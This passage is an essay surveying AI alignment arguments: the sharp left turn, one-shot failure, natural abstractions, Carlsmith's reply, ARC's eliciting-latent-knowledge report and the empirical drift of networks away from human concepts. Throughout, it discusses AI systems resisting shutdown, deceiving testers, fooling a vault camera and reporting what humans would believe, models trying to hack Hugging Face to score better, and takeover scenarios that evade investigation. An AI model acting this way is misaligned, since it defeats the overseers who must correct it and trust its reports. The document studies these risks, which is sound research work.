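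He reasons that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and get things done. An AI that learns them in one field can use them in another, so training keeps making it more competent. Nothing pushes it as strongly towards the particular goals its developers intend, because accurate thinking is useful for almost any goal. Competence can also work against earlier training. For example, an AI trained to accept being switched off may work out that it will achieve more of its goals if it stays on.

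Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes whose hunger and sexual desire led them to leave more descendants. These drives served reproduction well enough while apes could not reason about it. Humans can now understand what selection favoured, yet they invented condoms and still eat for pleasure. Humans also broke sharply with earlier trends in what animals can do, such as how high and fast they travel and how much they carry.

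He imagines a company called OpenMind whose AIs follow goals written in plain English, let designated characters remove them from games, avoid strip-mining in Minecraft and answer moral questions correctly. Its staff conclude that alignment was easy. After the turn, the training to accept shutdown fails, but the training that taught the AIs not to talk themselves into believing that bad outcomes are unlikely still works, because it made them think more accurately.

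The failure in this story could happen without a concept mismatch. OpenMind's AI could understand exactly what people mean by "shut down" and still resist it, much as o3 recognised that its plan to cheat went against the user's intention. Soares's argument supports a more limited worry about concept mismatch. If training gave an AI a goal based on a concept that only resembles the human one, greater intelligence would not by itself lead it to adopt the human concept.

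Soares lists several replies to his evolutionary analogy: natural selection was not a very intelligent designer, humans may not have risen so sharply above earlier trends, and culture may explain their advantage. He doesn't answer these in detail, and he grants that human developers, unlike natural selection, can foresee problems and adjust their training. He also says he does not mean an AI that rewrites itself to become smarter, since humans outdid other animals without doing so.

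*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the debate, also presents the opposite case, that alignment carries over further than capabilities. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AIs act on their own and how much people supervise them. This is plausible, because people who keep checking an AI's work can correct its goals each time it enters a new field, whereas an AI that teaches itself a field over a long period improves through its own successes without those corrections.

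Soares's view is also hard to test before the turn happens. He predicted that AIs would do better and better on measures of alignment until then, creating a false sense of security. The improvements that Leike reported at Anthropic therefore fit Soares's view as well as they fit the optimistic one. Soares admits that sceptics may stay sceptical until it is too late, and calls this inconvenient. He says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. AIs that pass certain levels of capability without a turn might also change it, but he does not say in advance which levels.

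### Only one chance

People can learn from a sudden failure if they survive it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that people will not survive the failure that matters most. Its online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, divides AI development into the period Before any AI is powerful enough to kill everyone and the period After, when one or more superintelligences could do so if they preferred to. It argues that developers must do all their trial and error Before, and that the results must still hold After.

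The supplement compares this to choosing a national dictator. You might make your co-worker Bob the mock dictator of a town to see if he abuses his power. But the townspeople are watching him and could still beat him up, so you learn little about what he would do with an army.

Developers could instead trick an AI into believing it has a chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that only a fairly weak AI would fall for this. Being told about a weapon is also different from having built one and understood it in detail. Reading the AI's mind might help. But to apply the findings to smarter successors, developers would need a theory of how minds change as they grow more intelligent, and they could not fully test that theory in advance.

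Yudkowsky restates the argument in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), with historical cases in which careful people could not undo a mistake. In 1982, engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to make its battery last longer. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna at the orbiter, so the lander could no longer receive updates from Earth, including one to fix the error.

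His reply to the gradual view is an analogy with the fall of France in 1940. France had left a gap in its line of forts at the Ardennes forest because its commanders thought German troops would need at least three days to get through, and probably a week. The invasion was continuous, with one battalion crossing the border after another. The French could watch it happen and learn from it, but they had no time to rebuild their defences. AI capability could likewise grow continuously but too quickly for people to respond.

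The essay does not claim that experiments on weaker AIs are useless. NASA learned a great deal from earlier probes but still lost contact with the Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was fuel vapour that leaked and built up during eleven months in space, under conditions that ground tests had not reproduced. Yudkowsky thinks that the step from today's AI to superintelligence is much larger than the step from a vacuum chamber to space, and that developers understand AI far less well than NASA understood physics.

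A commenter replied that this leaves the main question open. Both sides accept that there will be a first time when failure would be fatal, and that people can learn something before then. They disagree about how much of that learning will still apply then, and we can't estimate that from analogies with spacecraft and wars. The commenter seems right, because the historical cases show that careful testing can fail under new conditions, but not how often it will.

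*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* points out that the book selects failures, describing accidents in reactors and spacecraft but never mentioning the reactors that worked or the spacecraft that came back safely. The book compares AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings a greater reward until the top one explodes and kills everyone. The review argues that experience with AI so far does not suggest a single threshold like this. Defenders of the book would say that nobody should expect to see evidence of the threshold from the lower rungs.

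### If AI concepts cannot be translated into ours

If testing behaviour is not enough, developers might look inside the AI for the concept that guides its choices. In the approach Wentworth considers most hopeful, researchers would search the AI's internal concepts for one worth aiming at, then make it the target of the AI's own search for good plans. This requires a translation between the AI's concepts and ours that still works in new situations. Wentworth adds that researchers have to discover which concepts the network uses, rather than decide for themselves which internal structures count as concepts.

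He has reasons to think translation may be possible. In the AXRP interview he describes the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same concepts, that these are mostly the concepts people use, and that they come from information that still matters at a distance. Most details about a small part of the world, such as how each molecule in a bottle moves, get lost in noise. But a few facts, such as where the bottle is, affect things further away, so any mind that wants to predict or influence those things needs them.

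The way babies learn words offers some support for the hypothesis. They can learn what "apple" means from one or two examples, even though there are astronomically many ways to sort pictures into apples and non-apples. They must be inclined towards certain groupings before they hear the word. But a mind need not use familiar concepts to perform well. Wentworth notes that a system could in principle scramble all its information on the way in, unscramble it on the way out, and still behave perfectly.

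Wentworth and Lorell (2025) worked out in *Natural Latents* when a translation is guaranteed. They imagine two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations. Each has their own concept, which must account for everything the observations have in common. Alice wants to be sure that Bob's concept contains enough information to work out hers, whatever his turns out to be.

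By the theorem, she can be sure if and only if each observation is also enough on its own to reveal her concept. Temperature is the standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, two widely separated portions have the same temperature, and either portion is enough to reveal it.

The proof starts from the case where each observation reveals Alice's concept. The concept is then part of what the observations have in common, so Bob's concept must contain it. Conversely, Bob could use either observation alone as his concept, so his concept is guaranteed to contain Alice's only if each observation reveals hers. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result.

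The guarantee can fail. Suppose the observations are two batches of 1,000 coin flips, and Alice's concept is the coin's exact bias. The bias explains what the batches have in common, but either batch alone gives only a rough estimate of it. If Bob's concept is the first batch, Alice cannot recover the exact bias from it. If her concept is instead whether the coin usually lands heads, she can almost always recover it from either batch, unless the coin is close to fair.

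If Alice represents people and Bob represents an AI, the theorem is encouraging for any human concept that meets the condition. But it requires people and the AI to make the same predictions about the observations in question, and an AI that is much better at prediction may make different ones. The theorem also guarantees only that the information is there. A rule for extracting it could still be far too long for anyone to find, as Christiano and colleagues fear for a messy mismatch. Wentworth and Lorell also do not show that concepts such as harm or consent meet the condition. They see plenty of evidence that humans and AIs share many concepts in practice, but no general guarantee.

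Where translation fails, so does the reply to the option-switch example, because testers could ask how the AI's concept rates B but couldn't be sure that the question and answer meant the same thing to both sides. They would have only the AI's choices to go on, and those looked perfect at *c* = 1, 2 and 3.

### Carlsmith's reply: strange motives need not be catastrophic

Yudkowsky and Soares expect current training methods to give AIs a tangle of strange drives. They argue that a superintelligence with such drives would prefer a world that people consider worthless and would be able to bring it about. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks for himself, finds it plausible that the drives will be strange, but in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025) he disputes the conclusion that Yudkowsky and Soares draw from this.

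A strange mind will behave strangely in some unfamiliar situations, but for a catastrophe, the AI must behave strangely in the situations that matter, and in the specific way that leads it to seize power. Carlsmith compares AIs to image classifiers. Someone can alter a picture of a gorilla so that a classifier labels it a school bus, a mistake no person would make, but classifiers still work reasonably well on most new pictures. He also questions the comparison with evolution, because early humans had no concept of reproductive fitness that selection could have turned into a motive, whereas language models learn many human concepts from text before developers start to shape their behaviour.

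Carlsmith thinks the argument for doom comes from an older picture, in which developers build an all-powerful AI ruler and every flaw in its values is fatal. Developers can instead aim for an AI that follows instructions safely and refuses certain actions outright, such as resisting shutdown. An honest person simply declines to lie, rather than calculating how to minimise the total number of lies in the world. Someone with a slightly different idea of honesty would decline in slightly different cases, which would usually be harmless.

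In the option-switch example, an AI like this would reject B because of the kind of action B is, regardless of its score of 16.

Carlsmith also separates two changes that Yudkowsky and Soares tend to combine. An AI can become more intelligent, or it can keep the same mind and gain new options. Carlsmith wants developers to test an AI thoroughly at a fixed level of capability before trusting it with more power. The AI would still have options it didn't have during testing, but the same mind would be choosing among them. If capability rises very fast, developers may not be able to keep the two changes apart, which he finds more frightening.

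Carlsmith does not claim that the problem is solved. An AI must not take over the first time it could, and an AI that deceives its testers would undermine their attempts to predict its behaviour. An AI's refusals also depend on its concepts. To refuse to resist shutdown, it must recognise resistance, even in plans that no person has thought of. If it searches hard enough for ways to achieve a long-term goal, it may find a plan that its concept of resistance fails to cover, just as a determined search finds the altered picture of a gorilla. Carlsmith accepts that developers would have to block enough of these neighbouring plans, but he is not convinced that this would be very hard.

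## The case that mismatches stay hidden because wrong answers look right

In the invented example of 10,000 cases, every new error fell among the 1,000 that people could not check. That was an assumption, but Christiano and colleagues describe how ordinary training could produce this pattern. Their 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, is about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). This is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, including what humans cannot check.

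### A vault, a camera and a diamond

The earlier example of an AI guarding a diamond comes from this report. The AI runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery. The owners can watch the room through a camera but can't work the machinery. One part of the AI has learned to predict what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. People watch some of the predicted videos and judge how good they look, and another model learns to imitate those judgments. The AI searches through many sequences of actions and carries out one whose predicted video scores well.

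Some sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow. One might trap a robber, while another might let the robber steal the diamond and make the camera show a false picture. If both videos show a diamond on its pedestal, both sequences get the highest score.

The owners could install more cameras and point them at one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to depend on it, because a capable enough AI might find a plan that defeats all the sensors. The owners would need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

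The owners would rather use what the predictor has already computed. To forecast that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The owners therefore add a reporter, a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" If the answer is no, they can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

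### Two reporters with the same training score

The obvious way to train a reporter, which some optimists expect to work, is to start with questions that people can answer confidently. A weak AI operates the vault, people can tell what happened from the video, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs.

Two very different reporters could pass this training. A direct translator reads the diamond's location from the predictor's own model and translates it into human terms. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person would believe after seeing them, then outputs that belief.

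| What happens | Is the diamond in the vault? | What a person would believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robber fails | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No | No |
| The robber takes it after tampering clumsily with the camera | No | No | No | No |
| The robber takes it after tampering undetectably | No | Yes | No | Yes |

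The training questions come only from situations like those in the first three rows, because people cannot supply correct answers for the fourth. The two reporters give the same answers to these questions, so they have the same loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce), and the loss does not favor the honest reporter.

Human mistakes in the training answers would favor the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose people answer 10,000 training questions and get 100 of them wrong. The direct translator is marked wrong on those 100, while the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and gets a perfect score. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside and assume that the labels contain no errors, but the difficulty remains even under that assumption.

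The human simulator in effect uses "the diamond is in the vault" to mean "a person would believe that the diamond is in the vault". The two meanings differ only in cases where people are wrong, so developers cannot expose this concept mismatch by running more tests of the same kind.

Because the AI searches for plans that produce good-looking videos, it may also quickly find one that fools the camera, even if such plans are rare. A human simulator would approve that plan.

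### Better-informed labels

In Christiano and colleagues' worst-case exercise, a "builder" proposes training methods and a "breaker" tries to defeat them. The breaker does this by describing a possible world, including how the AI and people each represent it, and a bad reporter that the training could produce there. The builder can argue that the scenario is inconsistent or that training would produce the honest reporter instead. If neither argument works, the builder needs a new proposal.

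To win, the breaker needs a case where the reporter gives a plainly wrong answer, not a borderline one, to a simple question about the world, even though the AI understands the question and knows the right answer. The SmartVault story qualifies because the predictor predicts the video correctly only by taking the theft and the tampering into account.

The builder next proposes using labels from someone who knows more than the observer. A trusted human operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then records what really happened. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. The observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that copies the observer now gives the wrong answer, so training penalizes it.

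The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more careful person who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter answers every question in the new training set correctly, but it still fails if the AI later corrupts the computer's memory through a property of transistors that no human knows about.

The builder then gives people AI assistants to help them do science and learn about such properties. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these assistants are honest and work as well as anyone could hope. The breaker replies with the same worry as in the protein example, that an AI that only predicts may take much less computation to train than one that can also explain. Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the AI without it, since otherwise developers may not use it. Within that limit, the bad reporter can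 imitate the best-informed people the assistants can produce, and it starts to make errors on questions those people don't understand.

Finally, the builder skips science and proposes imitative generalisation, a speculative method that searches directly for the changes to people's model of the world that would let them make the best predictions. If it worked, people would know about the transistors and could label the attack. The breaker replies that the model that predicts best may not contain the concepts "diamond" or "robber", a problem called ontology mismatch. People who adopted that model could predict the video very well but could not tell whether the diamond was in the room.

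Christiano and colleagues do not think this settles the question. They compare the situation with aliens handing us the code of a simulation that we live in. Discovering the code ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but once we had it, we might match it to everyday objects in a few years, and the right match might be obvious when we saw it. Christiano and colleagues would still have to explain how people would recognise the right match for any model they might be given. Without that explanation, a search for a match that fits people's answers could find the human simulator again.

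Each improvement makes the bad reporter wrong less often, but the remaining errors are ones that the best available checkers cannot detect.

### Why a penalty on complexity might stop working

If the two reporters answer the training questions equally well, developers could try to favour the honest one in another way, for example by penalising complexity. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think about the world, while a direct translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's concepts to ours, which could be much shorter.

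A penalty on the reporter's length can stop favoring the direct translator as the predictor's model grows. Suppose a human simulator takes 1,000 pages to write down, whichever predictor it is paired with. A direct translator takes 200 pages for the first generation of AI, then 400, 800, and 1,600 for the next three. The penalty selects the direct translator in the first three generations and the human simulator in the fourth. In all four, the reporter correctly answers every question that people can check.

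This case resembles the earlier example of an AI that switched from option A to option B when its capability passed a threshold, except that people could see the result of that switch. Here the growth is smooth, the method has a good record, and nothing people can check changes when the method fails.

The page numbers are invented, and real dictionaries might not grow like this. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the growth with the earlier example of a rule that has to lead from fields up to people in a room. They admit this isn't very realistic and could not go on forever, but they think other gaps between AI and human concepts could have the same effect. If Wentworth is right that many kinds of mind arrive at roughly the concepts people use, the dictionary could stay short no matter how capable the AI became.

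Christiano and colleagues find penalising computing time more promising. The predictor has already computed what is happening, so a direct translator can look up the answer, while a human simulator must reason through the evidence as a person would. The direct translator's advantage might last as AI grows, but it disappears if the human reasoning that training requires is fairly easy and the predictor is so large that even looking up answers takes a lot of computing time. The researchers could not rule out that a clever set of training questions would keep the direct translator faster.

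They also considered rewarding reporters that answer early in the predictor's calculation, before it has worked out what the camera will show. An honest reporter can say the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has worked out that the robber takes it. The breaker imagines a robber who first tampers perfectly with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the tampering is complete, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether the robber will take it. A reporter rewarded for answering early can therefore answer sooner by saying what people will believe.

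Comparing answers across many situations might catch a human simulator too. In two nearly identical break-ins, it would report the tampering that people can see and deny the tampering that they cannot. But a bad reporter might learn to keep its answers consistent with each other, though Christiano and colleagues call their argument for this very far from watertight. They end the report unsure whether ELK has a fundamental difficulty or only technical problems with each method they have tried.

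### Reasons to plan for the worst case

The breaker can win a round with a story even if nobody knows how likely it is. Christiano and colleagues accept this partly because they fear that a method could fail with little warning soon after AI reaches human level. Their example is any method that relies on AI being unable to outsmart people.

The strict standard also makes research quicker. Christiano (2021) explains in *My research methodology* that it is often easier to think of one way a method could fail than to find out how it usually behaves. Researchers can reject many ideas on paper in the time it would take to build and test one. They also don't need to know what future AI will look like, because they consider such a wide range of possibilities. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* adds that average-case theorems are often much harder to prove than worst-case theorems,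 though another replies that this depends on the field.

The essay gives a different reason to concentrate on bad scenarios. Suppose the chance of success, *p*, follows an S-shaped logistic curve as researchers make progress. A little extra progress then raises *p* by an amount proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when success is 50% likely and about 0.01 when it is 99% likely. The same work therefore does roughly 25 times as much good when success is 50% likely. So researchers who are fairly optimistic overall can have good reason to work on scenarios worse than the one they think is likely. But this argument does not require a method to survive every plausible story.

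The central difficulty for Christiano and colleagues is "ontology identification", the special case of ELK in which the challenge is to work out how the AI's concepts correspond to human ones. They could not say whether it made up 50% or 5% of what remained to be solved. Much of the rest could come from AIs that contain learning processes or goals that arose in training without anyone designing them.

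Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists, and a 25% chance of progress within a year that would change the outlook. In the earlier post on methodology, he put the chance of finding an alignment method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He compared the task to problems in theoretical computer science, where researchers can often either solve a problem or explain why they can't. Even if worst-case alignment proved as hard as P versus NP, a long-unsolved problem in that field, he thought working on it would teach people something. He also suggested a roughly 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and only experiments would matter.

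### Hard in the worst case, easy in the usual one

Many problems that are very hard in the worst case cause little trouble in practice. Scheduling school lessons so that no teacher has to be in two places at once is NP-hard, and nobody knows a fast method that solves every instance. Schools still produce timetables because they seldom face the hardest instances. Some researchers suspect that ontology identification is similar. On this view, every successful AI project will have dealt with it somehow, but thinking about it directly may be no more useful than thinking about the hardest possible timetable.

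Defenders of the worst-case approach accept that training on easy questions might be enough to produce a direct translator. But they argue that people trust ordinary machine learning because systems have performed well on new examples in a great many cases, and that nobody has comparable evidence for the translation of concepts.

The comparison with timetables is also weak because anyone can check a finished timetable for clashes and see whether the software has failed, whereas a human simulator's wrong answers look just like right ones. Even if ELK is usually easy, developers need a way to tell whether it is easy in their case, and a model's good record on questions they can check doesn't show this. Experiments can help if the researchers grading a model have the answers but the people training it don't.

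Critics also find the breaker's stories unrealistic, because real networks do not simulate the world atom by atom or reason with a neat diagram of causes. In *My research methodology*, Christiano replies that a powerful model will probably do some of this simple reasoning, among much else, and he doubts that a method that fails on simple reasoning would work on complicated reasoning. He adds that he has seen no proposal that depends on the AI being messy.

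He does reject stories that contradict themselves. In one of his own, an AI predicted everything by simulating low-level physics in full detail. This was impossible because the computer running the simulation was part of the world it had to simulate. He found that a less extreme version, in which the AI reasons at an unfamiliar but simpler level, had the same problem.

How much detail makes a story plausible is a matter of judgment. One reader of the post said that the method required a fair amount of intuition and that they could not apply it. For any training method, that reader could imagine an untested circumstance in which the AI's habits of thought fail. Christiano answered that he keeps adding details, such as what the model learned and why that leads to disaster, until the story becomes implausible or he is convinced that the rest could be filled in. This is a reasonable way to find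 weaknesses, but it cannot establish how likely a training method is to fail.

### The Alignment Research Center's views since 2022

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped that a year's work would bring either significant progress towards a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) soon changed its approach. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from November 2022, keeps the example of the diamond and the cameras but looks for a way to detect when a prediction has an unusual cause. A video of a diamond normally results from a diamond being there. If developers understood why the predictor ordinarily predicts a diamond on the screen, they might notice when it predicts one for another reason, such as tampering. In October 2024, ARC's Jacob Hilton wrote in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* that the organisation was no longer pursuing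 most of the approaches in the ELK report.

Part of the difficulty was finding something to test. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes ELK as an idea that made sense philosophically but was hard to imagine testing on current models. ARC's newer work has produced more definite mathematical problems. The aim is to estimate how a network behaves by analysing its calculations, instead of running it on many examples and assuming that the rest are similar.

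*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in a personal capacity, illustrates the difference between sampling and ARC's kind of estimate with the question of how many whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them at random and finds that 520 do. Sampling gives an estimate of 52%. ARC's kind of estimate starts from a reason to expect half and adjusts only for the 1,000 numbers checked, which gives about 50.000002%. This estimate could be badly wrong if the reason is wrong, but it doesn't depend on unseen cases resembling seen ones, which is the assumption that makes a human simulator look honest.

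Rare failures are another reason to avoid sampling. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton considers developers who can run a model a billion times and want to know about failures rarer than one in a billion. If a failure occurs on one input in ten billion, a billion random tests have only about a 10% chance of finding it. Such failures matter because they can become much more common when circumstances change.

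ARC's hypothesis that its estimates can at least match sampling is about networks whose weights, the numbers that determine what a network does, are random. Training makes a network far from random, so ARC hopes to describe the structure that training adds. Its methods could then treat a trained network as a typical member of some more specific group, which would turn a worst case into something like an average case.

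A finished network may hide that structure. Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power could learn anything from its code beyond what it does with each input. If a model's weights were scrambled like that, inspecting them wouldn't reveal the structure. Under the worst-case standard, this possibility counts even if nobody thinks ordinary training scrambles networks this way. ARC therefore proposes watching all of training and recording each new structure as it forms, including any scientific fact the model learns that people don't know. On this view, developers who wait until a mismatch causes trouble may be too late to find it.

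The plan has large gaps. ARC has mostly put anomaly detection aside while it works on explaining ordinary performance, and nobody has yet stated the idea as a precise mathematical conjecture. The same researcher cannot say how it would work and suspects that nobody else at the centre can either, though many colleagues remain optimistic. Without anomaly detection, ARC has no settled way to distinguish a good world from one in which someone has hacked the cameras.

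On its website, ARC is still committed to the worst-case standard, but acknowledges that this standard may lead it to overlook methods that exploit the structure of realistic models. It also says that practitioners may be able to adapt before failures become catastrophic, which is what the gradual view predicts.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), written when he came back to lead the organisation, Christiano gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. By this he means that developers could no longer get competitive work from an AI without the AI taking over. In the other 70–80% of cases, he thinks the methods could work in principle, but developers might still apply them too poorly to prevent a takeover. A commenter strongly disagreed and saw no current technique with a real chance of scaling further.

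The ELK report called a worst-case solution ARC's "plan A". Christiano now describes ARC's work as the most promising single backup if more ordinary methods fail. He gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. He thinks it very likely that every behaviour of a network has a good explanation, but less likely than not that finding such explanations is practical.

He also doubts that visible failures will show researchers what to do. Models have already tried to hack into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, to score better on a task. He thinks an AI that tried to take over a government could be doing the same kind of thing with more intelligence, so researchers might not learn a new remedy from the earlier failure. If he is right, people could become convinced by early warnings that the problem is real and still not know how to fix it.

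In the comments, Christiano describes what ARC's methods might do if they worked. Developers could ask for the chance that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident, and the estimate would rise sharply when an AI began a takeover. This would fail if the AI took over so cleverly that an investigation would find nothing. Developers could instead ask what they would find if they shut down every AI and investigated at the most revealing moment. Christiano thinks answering such questions would achieve most of what people want, but calls it "still far from bulletproof". To close the gap, researchers would have to define what they want in terms of the causes of their observations, so that an AI could not satisfy them by changing only what they see.

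## Whether AI systems move away from human concepts in small steps as they improve

Thought experiments about diamonds and cameras can show how a mismatch might grow, but not how fast real systems move away from human concepts. Psychologists and neuroscientists have collected some of the data needed to measure this, mostly because they want to use neural networks as models of the human mind or brain. They compare dozens of networks, or many saved copies of one network during training, with the same human data. If plotting the results against capability gives a smooth curve, that would support the view that mismatches grow in small steps.

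Some of these studies measure representational alignment, which is how closely a network's pattern of similarities among things matches the human pattern. Others check whether a network relies on the same parts of a picture as people do, whether its word predictions track how quickly people read, or whether researchers can detect a human concept in its internal activity. These measurements can show how quickly networks move towards or away from human concepts. But most of the networks only label pictures or predict words, so the studies can't show whether that movement matters for a system's goals or what a system would do if it acted on its concepts.

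### Image classifiers became more accurate, then less human-like

Image recognition offers about a decade of networks to compare. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) tested 84 of them on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used as a standard test. Their human data came from two online games. In both, one player marked the parts of a photograph that mattered most for recognising the object, and a partner tried to name the object from those parts alone. The partner was another person for 200 photographs and a neural network for 196,499 others. The researchers combined many players' marks into a map of the important parts of each photograph.

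For each network, the researchers computed a similar map of the pixels that most affected its answer. They correlated the network's maps with the human maps and divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between the maps from one half of the players and those from the other half. A network that scores 100% agrees with people as well as people agree with one another.

The most human-like network, DenseNet121, had an agreement score of only 38%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement with people fell as accuracy rose. ConvNext was the most accurate network, naming 85.8% of the objects correctly, but its agreement score was 22%, the same as that of BagNet33, which was just 63% accurate. People mostly marked parts of the object, such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel, while the networks gave more weight to the surroundings. A crude control, the average of all the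 human maps, mostly marks the centre of the picture, and it did at least as well as half of the networks.

Two observers can look at the same parts of a picture but use them differently. To test for this, Fel and colleagues showed 199 people pictures with between 1% and 100% of their important parts visible, and gave them just over half a second to decide whether each one contained an animal. They gave the networks the same pictures and compared how quickly the people's and the networks' answers improved as more of the picture was visible. The more accurate networks again resembled people less.

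Brain recordings support the same conclusion. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) studied neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of two monkeys, a region that helps primates recognise objects. They fitted a formula that predicts the neurons' responses from a network's internal activity, then tested it on images left out of the fitting. Across 135 networks, the predictions got worse as ImageNet accuracy improved. Newer designs and more training data from the internet did not help. Each monkey saw only 14 pictures, but the researchers found the same trend in three public datasets with 104 networks.

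In a later review by the same group, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) give the fullest picture of the curve. They found that networks got better at predicting the responses of monkeys' neurons until they reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where the best of them explained about half of the variation in those responses. As accuracy rose further, the predictions got worse. They found a similar rise and fall with a second set of recordings and with the human maps, although the decline began at a different network each time. In the comparison with the second set of recordings, 111 networks were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the neurons' responses no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

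These results partly support the gradual view. The decline took place over many networks and several years, and no single release eliminated the resemblance to people. There was also an early sign of it. Linsley and colleagues note that earlier researchers had found a correlation of 0.92 between a network's accuracy and its ability to predict neurons' responses, but a weaker one among the best networks of the time. But the 2025 review describes the drop on the human maps after the peak as precipitous.

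The trend also reversed. For years, more accurate networks were better models of the brain, and many researchers expected this to continue, but later networks became worse models even as their accuracy kept rising. Researchers couldn't have detected the change from accuracy alone. They found it only because they had collected human maps and neural recordings to compare the networks with.

Design choices did not predict the drift either. Among the less accurate networks, the amount of training data helped to predict how well a network matched the neurons. Among the more accurate ones, Linsley and colleagues found that none of the factors they examined explained the differences, including the number of layers, the type of network and the variety of training data. They could reverse much of the decline by training networks on the human maps.

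Each point on these curves is a different network, so the curves do not show how one system changed as it developed. The trend lines in the 2025 review also follow the most brain-like networks at each level of accuracy, and many equally accurate networks were less brain-like.

The cause is also uncertain. Linsley and colleagues suggest that large networks have found visual strategies that are hard for biological brains to use. Fel and colleagues think it equally likely that newer networks rely on accidental patterns in ImageNet, much as the classifier in the earlier example used snow to recognise wolves. If they do, the mismatch will surface as mistakes on pictures that lack those patterns. But if the networks have found a better way of seeing than ours, there may be no wrong answers to reveal the mismatch.

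### Language models' expectations and human reading times

Studies of reading come closer to following a single system through training. They measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability a language model gives it as the next word. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has about 10 bits. People take longer to read words that surprise them, so researchers predict reading times from simple facts such as word length, then add a model's surprisal and measure how much the predictions improve. The improvement is largest for models whose probabilities best match readers' expectations.

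Early studies found that better language models predicted reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the reverse among newer models. They tested 17 models from three families, ranging from about 124 million to 66 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The reading times came from 181 people who read short stories and ten who read newspaper editorials. In every family, each larger model predicted reading times worse than the one before.

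The larger models' errors were mainly on names, nouns and adjectives. Suppose a rare name has a surprisal of about 10 bits for readers, 9 bits for a small model and 3 bits for a large one, which was trained on many occurrences of the name. Based on the large model's surprisal, we would expect people to read the name quickly, but they slow down.

In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, Oh and Schuler (2023) then looked for the point at which the trend reverses. They used eight Pythia models, which suit this purpose because they were all trained on the same text in the same order and their developers saved copies throughout training. Each training step covered about 2.1 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and the full run had 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens.

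For most of the models, the fit to reading times improved until about step 1,000, or two billion tokens, and then declined. Model size made no systematic difference to the fit at the peak, but by the end of training, the larger the model, the worse it fitted. When the researchers plotted the fit against how well each model predicted text, the points for models of different sizes lay on one continuous curve. Very small models, which the researchers trained separately, stayed on the rising part of the curve because they never predicted text well enough to pass the peak.

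This is the clearest case of a smooth drift, but it happened early and quickly. Step 1,000 comes less than 1% of the way through training, and *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (Oh, Yue and Schuler, 2024) reports relatively little change in the Pythia models after step 8,000. Most of the decline therefore happened within about 5% of the run. A developer who measured the models at every tenth of the run would take the first measurement at step 14,300, when most of the decline was already over, and would see almost no change in later measurements. The drift would look like a jump to that developer, just as Kulveit's steep slope does from a distance.

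Oh and colleagues also explain much of the decline by how well the models predict rare words. They sorted the words in four collections of reading times into five groups by frequency, and the disadvantage of larger models was greatest for the rarest fifth. Models of all sizes learned to predict common words first, and learning rarer words then improved the fit to reading times until about training step 1,000. From step 2,000, the larger models predicted rare words more accurately than the smaller ones, and their fit got worse because their predictions had become too accurate to match human reading. The larger models also made more use of distant context. When the researchers limited the models to the last few dozen tokens, the larger ones lost more of their ability to predict rare words.

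On this account, the skill that made the model's expectations more human-like kept improving until it exceeded human readers' skill, so nothing new has to appear in the model at the turning point. The same could happen with other skills, and people would then see a long period of growing agreement before the divergence began.

### What reading times reveal about concepts

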